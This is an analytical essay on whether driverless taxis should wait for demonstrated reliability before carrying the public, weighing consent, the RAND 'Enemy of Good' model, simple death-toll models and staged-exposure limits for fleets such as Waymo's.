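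Mileage figures can also add to the pressure because people can boast about them. Employees told Business Insider that Meyhofer wanted to impress Khosrowshahi with figures such as miles driven, and switching to one driver per car was a quick way to raise them. Companies should therefore publish their mileage, crashes and stranded cars every month, whether or not the mileage looks impressive, and break the mileage down by city, vehicle and level of supervision.

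## Should deployment wait until reliability is demonstrated?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company hurried its launch, which makes a simple rule attractive: no company may carry the public without a driver until it has demonstrated that its taxis are reliable. The argument for this rule has four premises:

- Other road users have not agreed to the risk.
- Companies can demonstrate reliability, to a useful degree, before launch.
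- Companies are poor judges of their own readiness.
- Waiting costs less than launching too early.

The premises about consent and self-judgment are largely right, but they support supervision more than delay. The case for waiting therefore depends mostly on how much a company can learn without launching and on the drawbacks of delay.

### Consent

At a California Senate hearing in March 2026, Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that Californians had been "guinea pigs" for the self-driving industry. Unlike passengers, who choose to get into a driverless taxi, cyclists riding beside one have no say. Cummings also saw benefits in the technology. She wanted remote staff to work in the United States and more data on cars that brake hard for things that aren't there, according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026).

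*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) treats testing on public roads as research on human subjects and applies the Belmont Report, which sets out the principles behind American rules on such research. Researchers normally need informed consent, must keep the risks low compared with the benefits, and must share both fairly. A company testing on public roads can't ask every pedestrian for consent, and the public bears the risk while the company keeps most of what it learns. The federal rules cover federally funded research, so they rarely apply to such companies, but the ethical problem is the same.

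Driverless taxis put other people at risk without their consent, as all drivers do. But people have accepted human drivers through laws that their governments made over a century, with a fairly good idea of the risk. A cyclist has little reason to complain about a taxi that is safer than the driver it replaced, but the company still has to show that its taxi is safer.

Emergency medicine has a way to handle missing consent. An unconscious patient can't agree to join a trial, so a review board can approve the research if the researchers consult the community and publish the results. Goedicke and colleagues argue that a public authority can play a similar role for automated cars, provided it has enough data to make an informed decision. California's review comes closer to that standard than the process in Texas, which relies on a company's written statement.

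In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), the law professor told the US Senate that communities should be able to restrict automated vehicles, although he would advise them against a ban. He thinks having the option to refuse them keeps public anger from building up.

Medical trials also begin before anyone has shown that the treatment works. Lack of consent is therefore a good reason to require independent approval, published results and a limit on the risk, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring proof of reliability before the first ride.

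### What a company can learn before launch

A company can find many faults before launch, especially those that occur often or that engineers can anticipate. Sound evidence from the design also reduces the road miles needed to demonstrate reliability, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues showed in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

Events that are individually rare make it hard to demonstrate reliability before deployment. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a circular problem in which only deployment at scale can remove the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is the reason not to deploy it. In their hypothetical example, a company collects 100 million miles of road data, uses them to build 10 billion miles of simulation, and checks the results with 10 million miles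 of road tests, but still misses many rare events.

Suppose there are 100 hazards, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. After collecting 100 million miles of data, a company would still not have encountered about 37 of them. Once it launched, its cars would meet one of those 37 about every 2.7 million miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in about five days.

Expansion also creates new hazards. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo spreads to more cities, its cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for.

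But companies can't blame every failure on this circle. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control. Lane closures and people directing traffic are ordinary parts of driving, and a company can recreate both on a track. A regulator can therefore reasonably refuse a launch until the company has tested such situations in hundreds of variations. Proof about deaths would be an unreasonable requirement, because it takes more miles than a company can have driven before launch.

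### Who should judge

Koopman (2023) told Congress that companies have significant incentives to put other road users at risk by cutting corners on safety. The usual answer is that a company knows its own system best and would suffer most from a bad crash. Cruise never recovered from its crash in San Francisco, and in November Waymo paused driverless freeway rides even in states where California's ban didn't apply.

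The threat of ruin is less effective when the consequences come late. Koopman, in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, notes that a recall might come only after a company's next funding round, and that a company will put its survival ahead of its internal safety goals. Uber's decision to put only one person in each test car shows how a company can weaken a protection while still expecting to avoid a serious crash.

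So someone outside the company should decide whether it can launch. That person could still approve a launch on incomplete evidence, and would depend on the company for most of the evidence. Requiring companies to wait doesn't remove this dependence, since a company willing to mislead a regulator can do so as easily after three years of testing as after one.

Smith suggests judging the company as well as the car. He thinks a car's safety is hard to determine in advance, but that officials can check whether a company explains its reasoning, admits failures and repairs the harm it causes. These checks are a sensible guide to how closely to supervise a company, but a weaker guide to whether its cars can handle a construction zone, because honest engineers also make mistakes.

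### The case against waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case against waiting in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND. They compared putting automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model used to calculate the results. The user enters how much Americans will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly people will adopt automated cars and whether those cars will increase travel. The user also enters how safe the automated cars are at first, how their safety improves and whether older ones can receive upgrades. From these inputs, none of which it predicts, the model calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars.

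Kalra and Groves compared selling driverless cars early with waiting in 500 scenarios. Selling early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples.

| | Launch when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
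| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting results in about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report. Anyone can rerun the model with other inputs, so its assumptions matter more than the family connection.

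The report's most important assumption is that the cars are already safer than people on the day they go on sale. As Koopman and Wagner point out, the report treats that safety as perfectly known. It therefore does not support launching a taxi that might be more dangerous than a human driver. Kalra herself said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

The report also assumes that cars improve mainly by driving many miles among the public. Kalra and Groves found that waiting did about as well as launching early only if safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible. Waymo's record makes such improvement look more plausible, because the company achieved its large reduction in injury crashes over less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. But Waymo drove those miles in a public service, so its record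 is better evidence for starting with a small deployment than for delaying deployment altogether.

Adoption matters because safer cars can still increase total deaths if they add enough traffic. If cars are 10% safer per mile, deaths rise once total driving grows by more than about 11%. Koopman expects cheaper rides to increase travel and notes that mass transit is safer per passenger-mile than cars. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train trip may therefore increase risk even if the taxi drives more safely than a person.

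Public reaction could undo the benefit of deploying early. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right policy probably lay between launching cars that are barely better than average and waiting for near perfection.

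### A small model

Suppose a fleet would drive a billion miles a year on roads where human drivers would cause 12.6 deaths over that distance. If the company launches now, its cars will cause 20% more deaths than human drivers for two years and then 80% fewer. Alternatively, the company could improve the cars by testing them without passengers and launch later. In this model, the testing harms nobody, and people drive the billion miles a year until the launch.

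| Policy | Deaths in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Lives saved over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep driving | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Launch now | 15.1 | 15.1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Wait, if testing takes two years | 12.6 | 12.6 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Wait, if testing takes three years | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0 |

Waiting leads to fewer deaths if the company can reach the same improvement without passengers in less than two and a half years, however many years the calculation covers. Launching now causes five extra deaths in the first two years, and each year without the improved cars causes ten extra deaths, so half a year of delay beyond those two years cancels the benefit of waiting.

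The answer also depends on how safe the cars are at the start. If they were 20% better than people for the first two years instead of 20% worse, launching now would save 15 lives, compared with 10 for waiting two years. But a backlash that shut down the improved fleet for a year would mean 10 more deaths, so waiting would be better if an early launch made such a shutdown at least 50 percentage points more likely.

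Nobody would know on launch day whether the fleet was 20% worse than human drivers or 20% better. Even after two billion miles, there might be too few deaths to tell. Human drivers would average about 25 deaths over that distance, and a fleet that was 20% worse would still have about a one in five chance of 25 or fewer. Data on injury crashes would answer the question much sooner.

The totals also don't show that the people who die because of an early launch are different from the people the improved cars later save, or that nobody asked either group to consent to the early launch.

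### What a delay would cost today

The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* says robotaxi enthusiasts rely on a "straightforward moral arithmetic", in which resistance to the technology holds back a revolution that would save tens of thousands of lives a year. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, make the case more carefully in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. They write that not adopting a safety technology means road deaths continue, which averaged about 108 a day in the United States in 2024.

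Supporters of earlier deployment compare automated driving with airbags, which carmakers kept improving after they reached the public. By one estimate, airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, while NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017. Waiting for a harmless airbag would have been a serious mistake. But most of the people airbags put at risk were riding in the cars and were also protected by them, so the comparison doesn't address the complaint of a cyclist put at risk by a taxi carrying someone else.

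The number of deaths a delay could lead to also depends on the size of the fleet. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers in cities would have about two fatal crashes. Suspending the service for a year would therefore lead to about two more deaths at most, even if Waymo's cars never had a fatal crash. A delay today could lead to tens of thousands of deaths only if it also held up a later fleet that covered much of the country.

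Injuries make a stronger case against suspending Waymo's service on city streets. By the company's figures, its cars would have about 620 fewer injury crashes a year than people driving the same distance. The difference would be about 260 if only the miles with a passenger aboard replaced human driving and the share of empty miles everywhere matched California's. Suspending the service until there is proof about deaths would forgo this reduction in injury crashes and stop the company from collecting that proof.

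A new operator has no such record, and pausing a fleet of 20 cars gives up almost no safety benefit. Governments can also reduce road deaths in other ways in the meantime. Smith points out that other wealthy countries have cut traffic deaths over the past 15 years without fleets of automated cars, while American deaths have risen.

### Staged exposure

Few people in this debate want either extreme. Jonathan Adkins of the GHSA opposes demanding perfection but wants officials to have the tools to monitor the cars. Koopman thinks it would be hard to justify holding back robotaxis that were already 100 times safer than human drivers, but that being "close enough" to human safety, with a lot of uncertainty, may not be good enough. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot seriously injured Dillon Angulo and killed his girlfriend. He asked California's senators to keep such systems off roads where nobody has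 proved them safe. The crash involved a driver-assistance system and a human driver, so it isn't evidence about robotaxis, but limiting robotaxis to certain roads and conditions would also make sense.

Staged exposure means starting with so few cars, on such easy roads, that even a bad fleet could do little harm, and expanding only as the evidence grows. In a similar proposal, Koopman and Wagner would let a company launch with less certainty than traditional safety engineering demands, provided it has tested as much as is practical, followed sound engineering practice and built a strong safety culture. After launch, the company would have to investigate near misses without waiting for crashes. They warn companies not to lower their initial standards by counting on later updates to fix the bugs.

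*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a mathematical method by Bishop and colleagues. The method uses a company's driving record so far to make a cautious prediction about its next stretch of driving, and that prediction limits how much the company may drive.

The fleet should grow slowly at first because, as Littlewood and Strigini showed, a record without failures is weak evidence about the future. By their reasoning, a fleet that has driven a million miles without a failure has only a 50% chance of driving another million without one, and a 90% chance of driving the next 111,000 without one. To grow faster, the company needs other evidence, such as track tests.

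A city could turn this into a policy with fixed limits. The example below uses Waymo's benchmark for human drivers of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, though a real policy would need a rate for the streets it covers.

| Stage | Limits | Expand when | Cut back or stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cars in one district, up to 30 mph, dry weather | 200,000 miles without an injury crash | 3 injury crashes in the first 200,000 miles |
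| 2 | 100 cars on surface streets up to 45 mph | 95% confidence that the injury-crash rate is below the human rate | 7 injury crashes in the first 800,000 miles |
| 3 | 1,000 cars on the same streets | 95% confidence that the rate is below half the human rate | 16 injury crashes in the first 5 million miles |

The first stage rules out only fleets with more than about four times the human crash rate. One injury crash would not end the stage, but would raise the distance required to about 315,000 miles. A fleet that matched human drivers would reach the stopping limit about 4% of the time.

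Now suppose a fleet has injury crashes at ten times the human rate. With 20 cars each driving 200 miles a day, it would reach three injury crashes in about 20 days, and the city would stop it. With 1,000 cars, it would have seven or eight injury crashes every day. Starting small greatly reduces the risk that officials accept on the cyclist's behalf, though the cyclist still has no choice.

Staging also does well in the small model. If a tenth of the fleet ran for two years and the cars improved just as fast, staging would save 9.6 lives over three years, nearly as many as waiting. It would save more lives than a full launch as long as the smaller fleet reached the same improvement in less than about two years and five months.

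The delay could be short. At 200 miles per car per day, a fleet with no injury crashes would finish the first stage in 50 days and the second in 40. A fleet as good as Waymo's would have about a 75% chance of passing the third stage after 5 million miles, which 1,000 cars would cover in 25 days.

Miles collected over four months in summer would include no school buses and perhaps no floods, so the policy should also set a minimum time that covers, for example, a school term and a rainy season. The city should fix the dates for checking results in advance, because a company that can check every day is more likely to pass by chance.

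Forbidden behavior has to be a reason to stop, as well as crash counts. Under the requirement proposed earlier for a city service, a single confirmed case, such as passing a stopped school bus, would suspend driving in the circumstances where it happened. Freeways would need their own stages, with tests at many different closures. New software should go to a small group of cars first.

Some failures appear only in a large fleet. Waymo's fleet overwhelmed its remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, but twenty cars would not have. Before each expansion, a regulator could require a drill in which many cars send requests for help at once or lose contact with the control center.

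Waymo already limits its exposure voluntarily, and the California DMV issues permits in stages. But the state doesn't require companies to demonstrate a particular crash rate before they add cars, so they can expand a great deal within one permit.

### Whether one company's record should help another

Waymo's record shows that driverless taxis can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on some city streets, but it is weak evidence about another company's taxis. Tesla's cars, for example, use different sensors, maps and software, and different people maintain and supervise them.

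The industry's claims do not clearly separate serious injuries from deaths. At the California hearing, Ariel Wolf, general counsel of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said that some data suggested automated vehicles had reduced serious injuries by 92%. He later described this as a reduction in fatalities of up to 92%. The New Republic attributes the same percentage to Waymo, for crashes with serious injuries or deaths combined. Waymo has still driven too few miles to show any reduction in deaths alone. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that only one company had published enough data for rigorous analysis by December 2025.

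A poor safety record also needs careful interpretation. Drive Sweden's *AV politics take center stage* concludes from 14 reported incidents in Austin that Tesla's robotaxis clearly don't yet outperform human drivers, but the incident count can't establish that without detailed mileage and a comparable definition of a crash.

The miles Waymo drove with older software count only partly as evidence for its own new software, so they should count far less for a competitor's system. A company that licensed Waymo's complete system would have a stronger case for relying on those miles, but it would still have to show that it could maintain the cars and respond when they got stuck.

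A regulator can learn more from a company's failures than from its successes. Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses and freeway closures, so regulators have good reason to test every new applicant in both situations. Goedicke and colleagues argue for sharing this kind of information because a dangerous road situation is dangerous for any company's cars. They would require companies to publish detailed data on crashes and near-crashes during testing, much as makers of medical devices must report serious malfunctions.

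Waymo's success may also be a reason to demand more of newcomers. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but says that expanding services must be "magnitudes safer". By Waymo's figures, a new service that only matched human drivers would have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo, so every passenger who switched to it from Waymo would make the streets more dangerous.
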